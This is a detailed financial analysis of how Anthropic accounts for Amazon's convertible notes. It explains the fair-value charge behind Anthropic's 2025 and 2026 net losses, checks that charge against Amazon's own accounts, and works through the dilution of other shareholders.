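At the end of each quarter, rollover notes convert into as many shares as the cap then allows. Room under the cap opens mainly when Amazon sells some of its shares, or when its percentage stake shrinks because Anthropic issues shares to others, for example to raise money, pay staff or buy companies.

New shares alone are unlikely to clear the backlog soon. For Amazon to hold all 3.48 billion shares within a 12% limit, Anthropic would have to issue enough shares to bring the total used for the cap to 29.0 billion, about 80% more than at the listing.

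Selling shares would let Amazon convert the notes faster. Each share it sells makes room to convert the notes into roughly one more, so Amazon could sell about 1.5 billion shares over time and still hold nearly as many as it started with. It may have to wait before selling. According to Ehsan, most existing holders agreed not to sell for up to 180 days after the listing, and certain holders of more than 0.5% agreed to wait up to 365 days.

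Amazon has a strong reason to convert the notes before maturity, when any left unconverted are repaid in cash. The principal still outstanding after the listing was between about $4.7 billion and $5.6 billion, depending on which of the two groups of notes converted first. If repayment means the return of that principal, Amazon would receive around $5 billion instead of shares worth $128 billion at the listing price. To avoid that, it would almost certainly sell shares, or waive the cap if the terms still allowed it.

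## Calculating the charge from a rise in the value of the shares

Amazon's notes gained value in 2025 much as the same number of shares would have. Anthropic's charge for that gain is either about $34 billion or zero, depending on which permitted accounting treatment it uses.

American companies follow accounting rules written by the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which organizes them by topic in the Accounting Standards Codification (ASC). The relevant topics are ASC 480 on what counts as a liability, ASC 815 on derivatives, ASC 825 on choosing to use fair value, and ASC 820 on how to estimate fair value.

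### When the money counts as a liability

A convertible note counts as a debt because the company cannot cancel its promise to repay. It therefore remains a liability even when the share price is so high that no sensible holder would ask for the money back.

A SAFE is harder to classify because the company normally has nothing to repay. ASC 480 covers contracts that a company settles in its own shares, and the classification depends largely on who bears the risk of a change in the share price. Suppose a baker owes a customer $500 worth of shares, at whatever price the next investor pays. If the price doubles, the customer gets half as many shares, still worth $500. The baker records a liability because the customer is like a lender repaid in shares instead of cash.

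A promise of a fixed number of shares, by contrast, can count as equity, because the holder gains and loses with the shareholders. But it must also pass tests in ASC 815, including that nobody can force the company to settle in cash. Many SAFEs fail this test too, because they entitle the investor to a cash payment if someone buys the company.

### When a company carries the liability at fair value

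Companies usually record debt at *amortised cost*, which is the amount borrowed, adjusted gradually for fees and interest. A company that borrows $1 billion shows a debt of about $1 billion until it repays, whatever happens to its share price. Since FASB simplified the rules in 2020, this has also been the default for convertible notes.

There are two main exceptions. Under ASC 815, a company must record the conversion right as a derivative, separate from the loan, if the right's value moves for different reasons from the loan's, the right would count as a derivative on its own, and the company does not already carry the whole note at fair value.

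The conversion right in a private company's note often doesn't count as a derivative, because the holder must be able to settle a derivative in cash or in something easily turned into cash, and shares in a private company are hard to sell. Other terms in the same note may still count as derivatives, such as a right to convert at a discount in the next funding round.

The other exception is the *fair value option* in ASC 825. When a company first records a note, it can elect to carry the entire note at fair value. It can do this for one note and not for another, but it cannot later reverse the choice. From then on, nearly every change in the note's value goes through net income. The option appeals to companies whose notes have several unusual terms, because valuing the whole note is easier than splitting it up and valuing the pieces.

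### Which treatment Anthropic uses

Anthropic carries each entire note at fair value. According to Cape Fear Advisors, its balance sheet showed the notes at $130.5 billion on 30 September 2026, although the principal was $6.2 billion.

The income-statement line lists the notes separately from derivative liabilities, so Anthropic almost certainly revalued the notes under the fair value option. If it had split them under ASC 815, the entire revaluation would have been recorded under derivative liabilities.

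Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, describes the charge differently in *The Anthropic Prospectus Arrives* (2026). He writes that it comes from "expensing the conversion option of the convertible bond", which sounds more like the split treatment. Both methods would produce nearly the same charge for these notes, because the share price is so far above the conversion prices that almost all of a note's value is in the conversion right.

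If Anthropic used the fair value option, the size of its 2025 net loss depends heavily on a choice it made when it first recorded the notes, in some cases as early as 2023. The company was then worth a small fraction of its later value, and the choice probably seemed a technical convenience.

The line does not include everything Anthropic revalues. According to *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026), the cash flow statement shows another $8.72 billion of non-cash charges on other financial instruments in the first half of 2026. These charges very likely account for the $7.7 billion left over after the operating loss and the main charge. The difference of about $1.05 billion is roughly the interest Anthropic could have earned in six months on a cash balance that rose from $20 billion to more than $120 billion.

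### Valuing a note that nobody trades

Under ASC 820, the fair value of a debt is the price a company would pay to transfer it to someone else. Companies rarely transfer debts this way, so the company usually looks at the price the holder could get for its side of the contract.

ASC 820 ranks the evidence for such a price in three levels. Level 1 is a quoted price for the identical item, such as a share on Nasdaq. Level 2 covers other market evidence, including quoted prices for similar items. Level 3 relies on the company's own estimates. Anthropic had no listed shares in 2025, so its notes would have been Level 3.

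A valuer typically starts with the price investors paid in the latest funding round and adjusts it for later events, such as faster sales growth or a new offer from investors. The valuer then divides the company's value among its classes of shares. Common shares can be worth less than preferred shares, because preferred holders are paid first if the company fails. A headline valuation usually does not reflect this difference, because it multiplies the price of the newest preferred shares by the total number of shares.

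The valuer then considers several possible futures. In each one, the noteholder takes the shares or the repayment, whichever is worth more, and the valuer weights the results by probability. For example, if a valuer in September 2026 saw a 70% chance of a listing at $76 a share and a 30% chance that Anthropic would stay private at $58.90, the price in its last funding round, the weighted value would be $70.87 a share.

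Those odds are invented, but the result is close to the $70.91 a share at which Anthropic carried the notes that month. The chance of a future listing can therefore add billions of dollars to a liability. Two competent valuers could also reach very different values, because raising that chance from 70% to 80% adds $1.71 a share, or about $3.1 billion across all the notes.

### Changes in the company's own credit

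When a company looks less able to repay its debt, investors pay less for that debt, so its fair value falls. If that fall were included in net income, the company would report a gain because it had become more likely to go bankrupt.

Large banks had this problem. In the third quarter of 2011, Morgan Stanley's revenue included $3.4 billion that arose because investors had become more doubtful about the bank's own debt. In 2016, FASB changed the rule for liabilities under the fair value option. The part of a change in value caused by the company's own credit now goes to other comprehensive income, which is separate from net income. The company still records the rest in net income as a gain or charge.

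For Anthropic, this part is probably small. Damodaran gives the company a bond rating of BB+, one step below investment grade, so its credit could improve, which would make its debt more valuable. But even if better credit raised the value of an ordinary $6.2 billion loan by a fifth, the increase would be $1.2 billion, less than 1% of the notes' value in September 2026. The actual effect would be smaller, because Amazon expects to receive shares and cares little about repayment.

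### The formula

The value of the notes can change because the notes become more or less valuable, because the company issues more of them, or because some convert or are repaid. Only the change in value is a charge, so the calculation has to remove the others:

**Charge = closing fair value − opening fair value − new money received + fair value of notes converted or repaid − any part due to credit risk**

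The calculation subtracts new borrowing because borrowing another $1 billion increases the liability without making the company poorer. It adds back the value of notes converted during the year because conversion removed them from the balance sheet, along with any gain in their value up to that point.

Take an invented company with a single $1 billion note that converts into 100 million shares. The shares are worth $12 at the start of the year and $50 at the end. (A real valuer would add a little to the opening value for the right to repayment, which protects the holder if the shares fall below $10.)

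| | Calculation | $ billion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Closing fair value | 100 million × $50 | 5.0 |
| Opening fair value | 100 million × $12 | −1.2 |
| New money received | None | 0 |
| Notes converted or repaid | None | 0 |
| **Charge** | | **3.8** |

The company's net loss increases by $3.8 billion and it pays out nothing.

Suppose instead that half the note converts midyear, when the shares are at $30. The closing liability is then $2.5 billion, for the remaining 50 million shares. The charge is $2.8 billion, which is the closing liability minus the opening $1.2 billion, plus the $1.5 billion that the other half was worth when it converted. Leaving out the converted half would give only $1.3 billion. The same mistake is easy to make with Anthropic's accounts, because some of Amazon's notes converted in 2025.

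### The same note under other treatments

The next table shows the first version of the example, in which nothing converts, under four treatments.

| Treatment | Liability at start | Liability at end | Charge for the year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole note at fair value | $1.2 billion | $5.0 billion | $3.8 billion |
| Conversion right split off as a derivative | about $1.2 billion | about $5.0 billion | about $3.8 billion |
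| Whole note at amortised cost | $1.0 billion | $1.0 billion | None, apart from any interest |
| Ordinary shares issued instead of a note | None | None | None |

If a company sells 100 million ordinary shares for $1 billion, or $10 each, its equity rises by $1 billion. If the share price later rises to $50, the new shareholders benefit, but the increase does not appear in the company's accounts.

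The two treatments give the same total equity once the note converts. At amortised cost, the $1 billion debt moves into equity. Under fair value, the company has by then recorded charges of $4.0 billion, including $0.2 billion from before the year began, and conversion moves a $5.0 billion liability into equity. The net increase is $1.0 billion, the same as if the company had sold shares instead of issuing the note. However, the charges remain in past income statements and in the running total of losses on the balance sheet.

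If Anthropic had carried the notes at amortised cost, it would have reported a 2025 net loss of about $8 billion, subject to some adjustment for interest. Its balance sheet in September 2026 would have shown the notes at roughly $6 billion instead of $130.5 billion. Readers would have had to learn from the footnotes that Amazon could exchange that debt for 1.84 billion shares.

### Testing the formula on the third quarter of 2026

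The third quarter of 2026 is the easiest period to check because Amazon reported no new notes and no conversions, so the charge equals the notes' closing value minus their opening value. Anthropic's charge for the quarter was $21.9 billion, so the notes must have been worth about $108.6 billion at the end of June.

Divided by 1.84 billion shares, that is $58.99 a share. Investors in the funding round of May and June had paid $58.90.

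The match is close enough to conclude that Anthropic's valuers were using the latest round price in June, with hardly any adjustment, and that nearly the whole third-quarter charge came from Amazon's notes, even though the line also covers derivative liabilities and SAFEs. In the following three months the value per share rose 20% without a new funding round, most likely because the listing was approaching.

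### Anthropic's valuations in 2025 and 2026

The main input for 2025 is the change in Anthropic's share price. Anthropic was worth $61.5 billion in March 2025 and $965 billion just over a year later, according to *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (Nolan, 2026). The table adds the valuations in between.

| Date | Valuation | Price per share, adjusted for the 2026 split |
| --- | --- | --- |
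| March 2025 | $61.5 billion | about $5 |
| September 2025 | $183 billion | about $13 |
| November 2025 | about $350 billion | about $25 |
| February 2026 | $380 billion | about $25 |
| May 2026 | $965 billion | $58.90 |
| 18 November 2026 | about $1.5 trillion, including future shares | $83.00 |

Only the last two share prices are actual prices. The others are estimates worked out backwards from May 2026, when a valuation of $965 billion at $58.90 a share implied 16.4 billion shares. Subtracting the shares sold in each round gives the approximate number of shares before that round. This ignores shares that Anthropic issued for other reasons, such as staff pay, so the older prices are probably a little too low.

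The November 2025 figure matters most because it is the closest to the end of the accounting year. That month, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion and Nvidia up to $10 billion, and CNBC reported that the deals valued Anthropic at around $350 billion. The February round supports that number. Its $380 billion valuation included $30 billion of new money, so investors valued the company at $350 billion before their investment.

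The late-2025 price, nearly six times the March valuation, is therefore the one to use for 31 December 2025. Using the September round instead would understate the year-end value by about half.

### Applying the formula to 2025

*Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) gives the filed net loss for 2025 as $41.965 billion, which agrees with the "almost $42 billion" in the leaked draft. Subtracting the operating loss leaves $33.9 billion. The following calculations treat all of it as the charge because the other items below the operating line were small.

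The only other input available is the $2.7 billion that Amazon paid for notes in 2025. Press coverage of the filing leaves out Anthropic's own values for the notes at the start and end of the year, the value of the notes that converted during the year, and any part of the change in value due to credit risk.

Later figures can narrow down the closing value. The notes were worth $130.5 billion at the end of September 2026, after a charge of $94.3 billion over nine months. Subtracting the charge leaves $36.2 billion for the end of 2025, or about $19.70 a share. The true value was probably higher, because some of the $94.3 billion must have come from notes that converted early in 2026 and so weren't in the September total.

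The 2025 charge sets an upper limit, because the notes that lasted until the listing cannot have produced more than the entire charge, assuming the notes that converted also gained value. The limit can be calculated by assuming that the notes Amazon bought in 2025 convert at $5.05, as the two known conversion prices suggest. Those notes then account for about 535 million shares, and the notes Amazon held throughout the year account for the other 1.31 billion.

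The opening price of $5 a share is also an estimate. Reports that Anthropic was in talks at a valuation of about $60 billion appeared in the first days of January 2025, so $5 is a reasonable guess for the end of 2024.

| 2025, $ billion | If shares were worth $19.70 at year-end | If shares were worth $23.40 at year-end |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Closing value of notes that lasted until the listing | 36.2 | 43.1 |
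| Opening value of the same notes | −6.5 | −6.5 |
| New money received | −2.7 | −2.7 |
| **Charge on those notes** | **27.0** | **33.9** |
| Left for notes that converted before the listing | 6.9 | 0 |
| **Total charge** | **33.9** | **33.9** |

On these assumptions, Anthropic valued the shares underlying the notes at between about $20 and $23 at the end of 2025, slightly below the estimated $25 in the November deals and the February round. A discount would make sense because the February round had not yet closed and the notes convert into nonvoting common shares. If the opening price was lower than $5, the upper limit falls and the discount is larger.

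The reported charge is therefore about the size expected from the share count and the rise in the valuation. This calculation is too rough to confirm the charge to the nearest billion, because a $1 difference in the year-end share price changes the result by at least $1.84 billion, and the year-end price is uncertain by more than $1.

Amazon's late purchases may account for more than a fifth of the charge. If the $2.7 billion of notes that Anthropic issued to Amazon in 2025 convert at $5.05, they were worth between $10.5 billion and $12.5 billion by December. That increase would account for $8 billion to $10 billion of the charge.

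Much of that gain may have built up before Anthropic issued the notes, if it was already recording its agreement to sell them as a derivative liability. That liability would have become part of the new note when Amazon paid. Changes in the value of both appear on the same line of the income statement, so the total charge for the year would be the same, but more of it would fall in the quarters before the purchase.

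The half-year results show when the charge built up. Anthropic's net loss for the first half of 2025 was $13 billion, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic logged net loss of over US$80 billion* (2026), which carried the Reuters report. Subtracting the operating loss for each half of the year leaves the charge and the other items:

| $ billion | January to June 2025 | July to December 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
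| Net loss | 13.0 | 29.0 |
| Operating loss | 2.1 | 5.9 |
| **Charge and other items** | **10.9** | **23.0** |

About two-thirds of the charge fell in the second half, which fits the rise in Anthropic's valuation from $183 billion to $350 billion between September and November. The first-half loss of almost $11 billion is harder to explain, because the March round should have added very little if the notes started the year at a price close to that round's.

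Perhaps the opening value was well below the March price, or the valuers had already raised their estimate by the end of June, ahead of the September round. The notes outstanding in that half could probably convert into two or three billion shares, so a $10.9 billion increase is roughly $4 to $5 a share, enough to almost double a $5 price. ASC 820 allows an increase before a new round because a company has to estimate what a buyer would pay on the reporting date, and a buyer in June 2025 would have known that Anthropic's revenue was growing very quickly.

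### The charge after the listing

The revaluations continue after the listing because about 1.55 billion shares still depend on the rollover notes. Every $1 rise in Anthropic's share price therefore adds about $1.55 billion to what the company owes. A rise of 37 cents produces a paper charge as large as the operating loss for the third quarter.

As capefearadvisors points out, Anthropic now values the notes against a listed share price in each quarterly report. It may still adjust for the delay before the notes can convert, but it no longer has to estimate what a share is worth.

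The charge for the fourth quarter of 2026 depends on the closing share price on 31 December. The only price needed before that is the one on the day some of the notes converted. The estimate below uses the offering price of $83, set on 18 November, for that conversion and, to begin with, for the end of the quarter as well:

| Fourth quarter of 2026, at $83 a share | $ billion |
| --- | --- |
| Closing value of the rollover notes | 128.5 |
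| Opening value of all the notes, 30 September | −130.5 |
| New money received | 0 |
| Value of the notes that converted at the listing | +24.3 |
| **Charge** | **22.3** |

The liability falls by $2 billion over the quarter, but there is still a charge of $22.3 billion. Comparing the two balance sheets alone would suggest a small gain. Added to the charge for the first nine months, this would bring the 2026 total to about $116.6 billion, more than three times the 2025 figure.

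The estimate rests on several simplifications:

- The notes that converted at the listing were worth the offering price. Using a higher market price on the day they converted would increase the charge by about $0.3 billion for each extra dollar.
- Anthropic issued no other notes during the quarter, under its chip-rental agreement with Broadcom or any other contract, and its derivative liabilities did not change in value.
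- There is no discount for the wait before conversion, and no part of the change goes to other comprehensive income.
- The opening value, which comes from unaudited accounts, is correct.

With everything else the same, other share prices on 31 December give very different results.

| Share price on 31 December 2026 | Value of the rollover notes | Effect on fourth-quarter net income |
| --- | --- | --- |
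| $60.00 | $92.9 billion | Gain of $13.3 billion |
| $68.60 | $106.2 billion | Close to zero |
| $83.00 | $128.5 billion | Charge of $22.3 billion |
| $100.00 | $154.8 billion | Charge of $48.6 billion |
| $120.00 | $185.7 billion | Charge of $79.5 billion |

The charge disappears at a share price well below the offering price because Anthropic was carrying the notes at $70.91 a share in September. Anthropic would still record a charge for the rise in its share price even if investors who paid $83 lost up to 17% of their money by the end of the year.

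If the shares are worth less than about $68.60 each, the same formula produces a gain. Anthropic could then report a net profit for a quarter in which it lost money on its operations and its shares fell in value. The effect would be just as large in later quarters. For example, a fall from $83 to $73 between the end of December and the end of March would add about $15.5 billion to net income.

The sensitivity should decline as more notes convert, and may fall slightly at the end of December. The underwriters exercised their option to buy another 147 million shares, as Anthropic (2026) announced when the offering closed on 20 November, and a larger share count raises the number of shares Amazon can hold under its 12% cap. The increase is probably enough for only 15 million to 20 million of the remaining 1.55 billion shares, which would reduce the effect of a $1 price change by about 1%.

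## Checking the charge against Amazon's accounts

Amazon's accounts show a gain of about $37 billion on its Anthropic notes in 2025, roughly 8% more than Anthropic's $33.9 billion charge. Each company estimates the notes' value separately, so the similar totals are good evidence that the charge is about the right size. Amazon recorded most of its gain outside net income, so the two companies' net incomes do not match in the same way.

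### Finding the notes in Amazon's filings

Amazon's balance sheet has no line for Anthropic. The investment is part of "Other assets", which totaled $122.6 billion at the end of 2025 and also includes films, music and deferred tax. Calcbench's *Amazon Offers Glimpse Into AI Investments* (2026) recommends searching the quarterly report for "Anthropic", which leads to a passage in the footnote on financial instruments. In the annual report, the equivalent passage is in Note 1, among the accounting policies.

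Calcbench writes that Amazon invested $8 billion in the notes in the fourth quarter of 2025, but Amazon's footnote gives that as the total invested since the third quarter of 2023. Anyone who used Calcbench's date to calculate the 2025 gain would subtract $5.3 billion too much for new investment.

| Date | Fair value of Amazon's notes | Main changes since the previous date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 31 December 2024 | $13.8 billion | – |
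| 31 December 2025 | $45.8 billion | $2.7 billion of new notes, two conversions, a large rise in value |
| 31 March 2026 | $42.2 billion | One conversion, a small rise in value |
| 30 June 2026 | $97.9 billion | A rise in value, in the quarter of the $965 billion funding round |
| 30 September 2026 | $146.2 billion | A rise in value before the listing |

The year-end values come from the *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements* in Amazon's audited 2025 annual report. The 2026 values come from unaudited quarterly reports, as relayed by 董 for June and Cape Fear Advisors for September.

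The fall in early 2026 happened because about $4.9 billion of notes became preferred stock, not because of a loss. The rest of the change was a gain of $1.3 billion.

### Amazon's gain on the notes in 2025

Amazon's notes were worth $32.0 billion more at the end of 2025 than at the start. Finding the gain means adjusting that increase for new notes and conversions, as with Anthropic's charge. Amazon does not state what the converted notes were worth at the time, but its other figures allow two estimates:

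- Amazon carried its Anthropic preferred stock at $14.8 billion at the end of 2025. It had raised the value of that stock by $7.2 billion since the conversions, so the starting value was about $7.6 billion.
- Amazon recorded gains of $5.6 billion when the notes converted. It had paid about $1.7 billion for them, which makes $7.3 billion.

| 2025 | $ billion |
| --- | --- |
| Closing value of the notes | 45.8 |
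| Opening value of the notes | −13.8 |
| New notes | −2.7 |
| Value of the notes that converted | +7.3 to +7.6 |
| **Amazon's gain** | **36.6 to 36.9** |
| **Anthropic's charge** | **33.9** |

The uncorrected $32.0 billion is closer to Anthropic's charge, but only by luck, because its two errors partly cancel.

The remaining difference is $2.7 billion to $3.0 billion. The notes outstanding at year-end could convert into about two billion shares, so a gap of about $1.40 between the two companies' estimates of the gain per share would explain the difference. Amazon's gain is larger than Anthropic's entire charge, so SAFEs, derivative liabilities and other investors' notes probably contributed little to the charge.

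Amazon's figures also help explain Anthropic's loss of almost $11 billion below the operating line in the first half of 2025. Dividing Amazon's opening value by the estimated share count gives a little over $5 a share, which is close to the March price. The pre-tax value of all Amazon's investments of this type rose by only $48 million in the first quarter of 2025. If Anthropic's valuers used similar prices, most of that loss built up between April and June, well before the September round.

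### Why Amazon's net income does not mirror Anthropic's loss

Amazon classifies the notes as *available-for-sale*, a category for debt investments that a company neither trades actively nor plans to hold until repayment. It reports them at fair value but records the gains in other comprehensive income instead of net income. When a note converts, Amazon moves the gain on it into net income.

Amazon accounts for the preferred stock differently, first recording it at its fair value on conversion. After that, Amazon changes the value only when a new price becomes observable, for example in a funding round, or when the investment is impaired. These changes go straight into net income.

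For example, suppose the hypothetical $1 billion note from the previous section converts into 100 million shares in the second year, when each share is worth $50, and a later funding round prices the shares at $60.

| $ billion | Holder's other comprehensive income | Holder's net income | Issuer's net income |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Year 1: the note rises from $1.2 billion to $5.0 billion | +3.8 | 0 | −3.8 |
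| Year 2: the note converts | −4.0 | +4.0 | 0 |
| Year 2: the new round raises the share price to $60 | 0 | +1.0 | 0 |

(The $4.0 billion includes a gain of $0.2 billion from before the first year.)

The holder records its profit a year after the issuer records its loss. The last $1.0 billion has no counterpart in the issuer's accounts, because the issuer does not revalue shares it has already issued.

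Amazon's results for the first quarter of 2026 contain both effects. Its net income included $16.8 billion of pre-tax gains from Anthropic. Of this, $12.3 billion was an increase in the value of the preferred stock, and Anthropic recorded no charge for that increase. The other $4.5 billion was the gain on notes that converted, and Amazon's annual report suggests that about $3 billion of it had built up by the end of 2025. The notes gained only $1.3 billion that quarter, which neither amount measures.

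In the third quarter, by contrast, the notes gained $48.3 billion, but Xinhua's *Amazon Q3 net sales rise 12 pct, net income declines* (2026) reported that Amazon's net income fell 2.4%, to $20.69 billion. Amazon attributed the decline mainly to the $9.5 billion of Anthropic gains it had recorded a year earlier. Without a new funding round or a conversion, almost none of the notes' gain reached net income.

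| $ billion, before tax | Amazon's gain on the notes | Anthropic gains in Amazon's net income | Anthropic's charge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2025 | 36.6 to 36.9 | 12.8 | 33.9 |
| January to June 2026 | 57.0 | 67.3 | 72.4 |
| July to September 2026 | 48.3 | less than 0.1 | 21.9 |

The middle column includes gains on converted notes that Amazon had already counted in other comprehensive income, so adding it to the first column would count those gains twice.

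The totals for the first half of 2026, $67.3 billion and $72.4 billion, are close, but about $62.8 billion of Amazon's figure came from preferred stock, including an estimated $50.5 billion in the second quarter. That estimate is the change in the stock's value minus the $10 billion Amazon invested that quarter. It is consistent with Amazon's *Net sales increased 20% year-over-year* (2026), which reports $53.4 billion of other income for the quarter, "primarily from our investments in Anthropic".

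When Amazon bought the notes, it could have elected to record all changes in their value in net income, as Anthropic did. Its pre-tax profit for 2025 would then have been about $31 billion higher.

### Two values for the same notes

On 30 September 2026, Amazon valued the notes at $146.2 billion and Anthropic valued them at $130.5 billion. The difference of $15.7 billion is more than twice the amount Amazon originally lent. Cape Fear Advisors, which identified the gap, expected the holder's and issuer's valuations to differ somewhat but called the size of this gap unexplained.

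The gap also reversed over the summer. At the end of June, Anthropic's value of about $108.6 billion was $10.7 billion higher than Amazon's. Dividing each value by the 1.84 billion shares gives a price per share to compare with those in the funding rounds.

| Date | Amazon's value per share | Anthropic's value per share | Latest price from investors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 31 December 2025 | about $22 to $23 | about $20 | about $25 |
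| 30 June 2026 | $53.19 | $58.99 | $58.90 |
| 30 September 2026 | $79.44 | $70.91 | $58.90 |

The December values are estimates that exclude the notes converted in early 2026. Anthropic's estimate is the rougher of the two because it comes from subtracting the company's later charges from its September value.

In the third quarter, Amazon raised its estimate of Anthropic's value per share by 49%, while Anthropic raised its own estimate by 20%. Much of the difference was in timing. Amazon's gain was more than double Anthropic's charge for the third quarter, but only about 12% larger over the first nine months of 2026, at $105.3 billion compared with $94.3 billion.

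Amazon carried its preferred stock at an even lower value, $56.40 a share. The stock and the notes convert into the same class of common shares, but Amazon valued the notes about 40% higher because it could include its expectations of a listing. It could revalue the preferred stock only when there was a new observable price. Valuing the preferred stock at $79.44 as well would have added about $38 billion to Amazon's assets.

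The $56.40 is also slightly below the $58.90 that investors paid in the latest round. Amazon may have adjusted for differences in rights between its shares and the newer ones, but this is a guess.

### Possible reasons for the gap

Amazon's filings list the inputs to its estimate, including the likely timing and type of a listing or sale, anticipated share offerings, and discounts for investments that are hard to sell. The filings do not give values for any of these inputs.

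Amazon most likely applied a large discount in June and removed most of it as the listing approached. Its June valuation was about 10% below the latest round price, which is consistent with such a discount, and its September valuation was 35% above that price. Amazon probably also expected a high offering price. These are inferences from the numbers, since neither company has published its calculation.

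Anthropic may have been more cautious in September about whether the listing would happen and at what price. It may also have applied a discount because the ownership cap would delay most of the conversion. Either could account for several dollars a share, but there is no direct evidence for either one.

Cape Fear Advisors also mentions the effect of Anthropic's own credit, but this is a weak explanation. A buyer of the notes would take on the same risk that Anthropic might not pay, so poor credit should lower Amazon's value too. The credit effect also cannot easily explain why Anthropic had the higher value in June.

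Anthropic could have had a motive to choose a low value, which would reduce the loss in its prospectus. But the June figure is evidence against a consistent bias toward low values, because using Amazon's value at that date would have reduced Anthropic's reported loss for the first half of 2026 by $10.7 billion.

### Comparing both values with the $83 offering price

By capefearadvisors' calculation, the shares promised under the notes were worth $6.6 billion more at the $83 offering price than Amazon's September value, and $22.3 billion more than Anthropic's.

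Amazon's estimate was closer to the final offering price, but it was not necessarily the better estimate for 30 September. Anthropic set the offering price seven weeks later, after publishing its third-quarter results and seeing the demand for the shares. On 17 November, Anthropic was still advertising a price range with a midpoint of $74, which was closer to its own estimate of $70.91 than to Amazon's $79.44. Amazon's estimate was above the top of that range.

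The $83 price was also for shares that the public could trade immediately. A buyer of the notes on 30 September would have risked the listing failing and, even if it succeeded, would have had to wait before most of the notes could convert. Some discount from the eventual market price was therefore reasonable.

The listing should also bring much of Amazon's delayed gain into its net income. At $83 a share, Amazon's preferred stock became common shares worth $136.4 billion, about $43.9 billion more than their September value. About $23 billion more, from the notes that converted, would move from other comprehensive income to net income. Together, the two gains would add about $67 billion to Amazon's pre-tax profit for the fourth quarter of 2026, assuming Amazon values its nonvoting shares at the full listed price and the price ends the year at $83. Anthropic will record no charge for the rise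 in the preferred stock's value.

### How much judgement the 2025 charge contains

Amazon's figures support the size of the 2025 charge and the explanation that nearly all of it came from the notes. They are weaker evidence that Anthropic was worth $350 billion at the end of that year. Both companies had the same funding rounds to work from, so if investors overpaid, both estimates would be too high.

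Working backwards from September 2026 gives an Anthropic valuation of about $41 billion for all the notes at the end of 2025, compared with Amazon's $45.8 billion. If Anthropic had used Amazon's closing value but kept its own opening value, its charge would have been about $38.6 billion and its net loss almost $47 billion. Using Amazon's values for both dates gives a charge of just under $37 billion and a net loss of about $45 billion. The choice of valuation therefore changes the net loss by a few billion dollars, but the charge is more than four times the operating loss under either company's valuation.

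## Judging whether the charge is a real cost

The charge records a real shift of value from Anthropic's other shareholders to Amazon, but it is a poor guide to what Anthropic spent in 2025 or how well its business did. Most people who argue about the charge accept the same figures but disagree about whose cost to measure.

### The case for disregarding it

Anthropic paid no cash for the charge in 2025, and it will never have to pay anything close to the notes' carrying value. Even if none of the notes left after the listing convert, repaying them would take around $5 billion, compared with the $130.5 billion shown on its balance sheet in September 2026.

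The charge also grows when the company does well, because a higher valuation increases the charge and therefore the net loss. Anthropic made its first operating profit, $974 million, in the second quarter of 2026. Its net loss that quarter was $66.3 billion, the largest of any quarter in the prospectus (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic's first profitable quarter came with a $66.3bn net loss*). In the first quarter, it lost $1.7 billion on operations, but its net loss was only $14.4 billion.

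EconoTimes' *PitchBook says accounting drives Anthropic's $80.7 billion loss* (2026) reports that a senior analyst at PitchBook, a firm that collects data on private companies, also distinguished the valuation-related charges from the costs of running the business. The analyst was discussing the first half of 2026 in a television interview, but the reasoning applies equally to 2025, when the same notes were gaining value.

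The income statement also leaves out most of the rise in Anthropic's valuation that led to the charge. The valuation rose from about $60 billion to about $350 billion during 2025. Roughly an eighth of that rise went to the noteholder, and Anthropic recorded that part as a loss. Nearly all the rest went to its shareholders, and companies do not record a rise in the value of their own shares as income.

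Conversion removes the liability without any payment. Three weeks before the listing, Mowshowitz dismissed the first-half 2026 loss because the notes were "already de facto converted". He was right about Amazon's incentives, but the conversion was not legally complete, because Anthropic still had 84% of the promised shares to issue after the listing.

His description also implies that anyone who treats the notes as converted has to count the many shares they convert into.

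### What the notes cost other shareholders

Amazon gets 1.84 billion shares for $6.2 billion of principal. At the $83 offering price, capefearadvisors values those shares at about $152.8 billion. Amazon gets almost six times as many shares as Anthropic's seven suppliers bought at the listing, for less than a quarter of the money.

Amazon's shares reduce everyone else's percentage of the company. To estimate that loss in dollars, suppose Anthropic could have cancelled all the notes on the day of the listing by repaying the $6.2 billion. If every note were converted instead, there would be 14.77 billion shares, worth $1,225.7 billion at $83 each. The table shows how that same total value would be divided if the notes were converted and if they were repaid.

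| | All notes converted | All notes repaid in cash |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Value left for shareholders | $1,225.7 billion | $1,219.5 billion |
| Number of shares | 14.77 billion | 12.93 billion |
| Value per share | $83.00 | $94.34 |
| Stake of someone with 100 million shares | 0.68% | 0.77% |

The notes therefore cost the other shareholders $11.34 a share, or $146.6 billion in all. The calculation leaves out staff options and other future shares. It also assumes that the investors who paid $83 knew the rest of Amazon's shares were coming, which the prospectus disclosed.

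If investors who bought shares at $83 knew about the notes, the price they paid already allowed for the notes, and the cost fell on the founders, employees and earlier investors who owned shares while the price rose. After that purchase, Amazon and the new shareholders gain or lose the same amount on each share.

It is easy to count the notes twice when valuing the shares. An analyst who thinks the whole business is worth $1,225.7 billion can subtract the $128.5 billion of notes that remained after the listing and divide by the 13.22 billion shares outstanding, or ignore the liability and divide by 14.77 billion shares, which includes those issued on conversion. Either method gives $83 a share. Subtracting the notes and also using the larger share count gives $74.30, which is too low because it deducts the same obligation twice. An analyst who treats the notes as converted but forgets to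 add the new shares gets $92.72, which is too high.

Accountants apply the same logic to diluted earnings per share, which is profit divided by a share count that includes shares the company may have to issue. When a company counts the shares from a convertible note, it also adds the charges on that note back to profit.

### The same dilution without a charge

The charge does not simply measure dilution, because two financings can dilute shareholders equally and produce different charges. For example, before it bought more stock at the listing, Google had about 1.65 billion Anthropic shares, worth $137.3 billion at the offering price, or nine-tenths of the value of Amazon's claim under the notes. Anthropic recorded no charge as Google's shares rose in value, except on any that Google may first have held as notes.

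About $4.0 billion of the later Amazon notes appear to convert at $5.05 a share, which gives Amazon 795 million shares. Investors in the March 2025 funding round paid about $5 a share, so $4.0 billion would have bought roughly 800 million shares in that round. Either deal would dilute the other shareholders by almost the same amount. Yet by the time a share is worth $83, Anthropic has recorded about $62 billion of charges on the notes and none on the ordinary shares.

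Anthropic accounts for shares given to staff in yet another way. A company normally estimates the value of the shares on the day it grants them and spreads that expense over the period the employee must work to earn them. The expense stays the same even if the shares later rise twentyfold in value.

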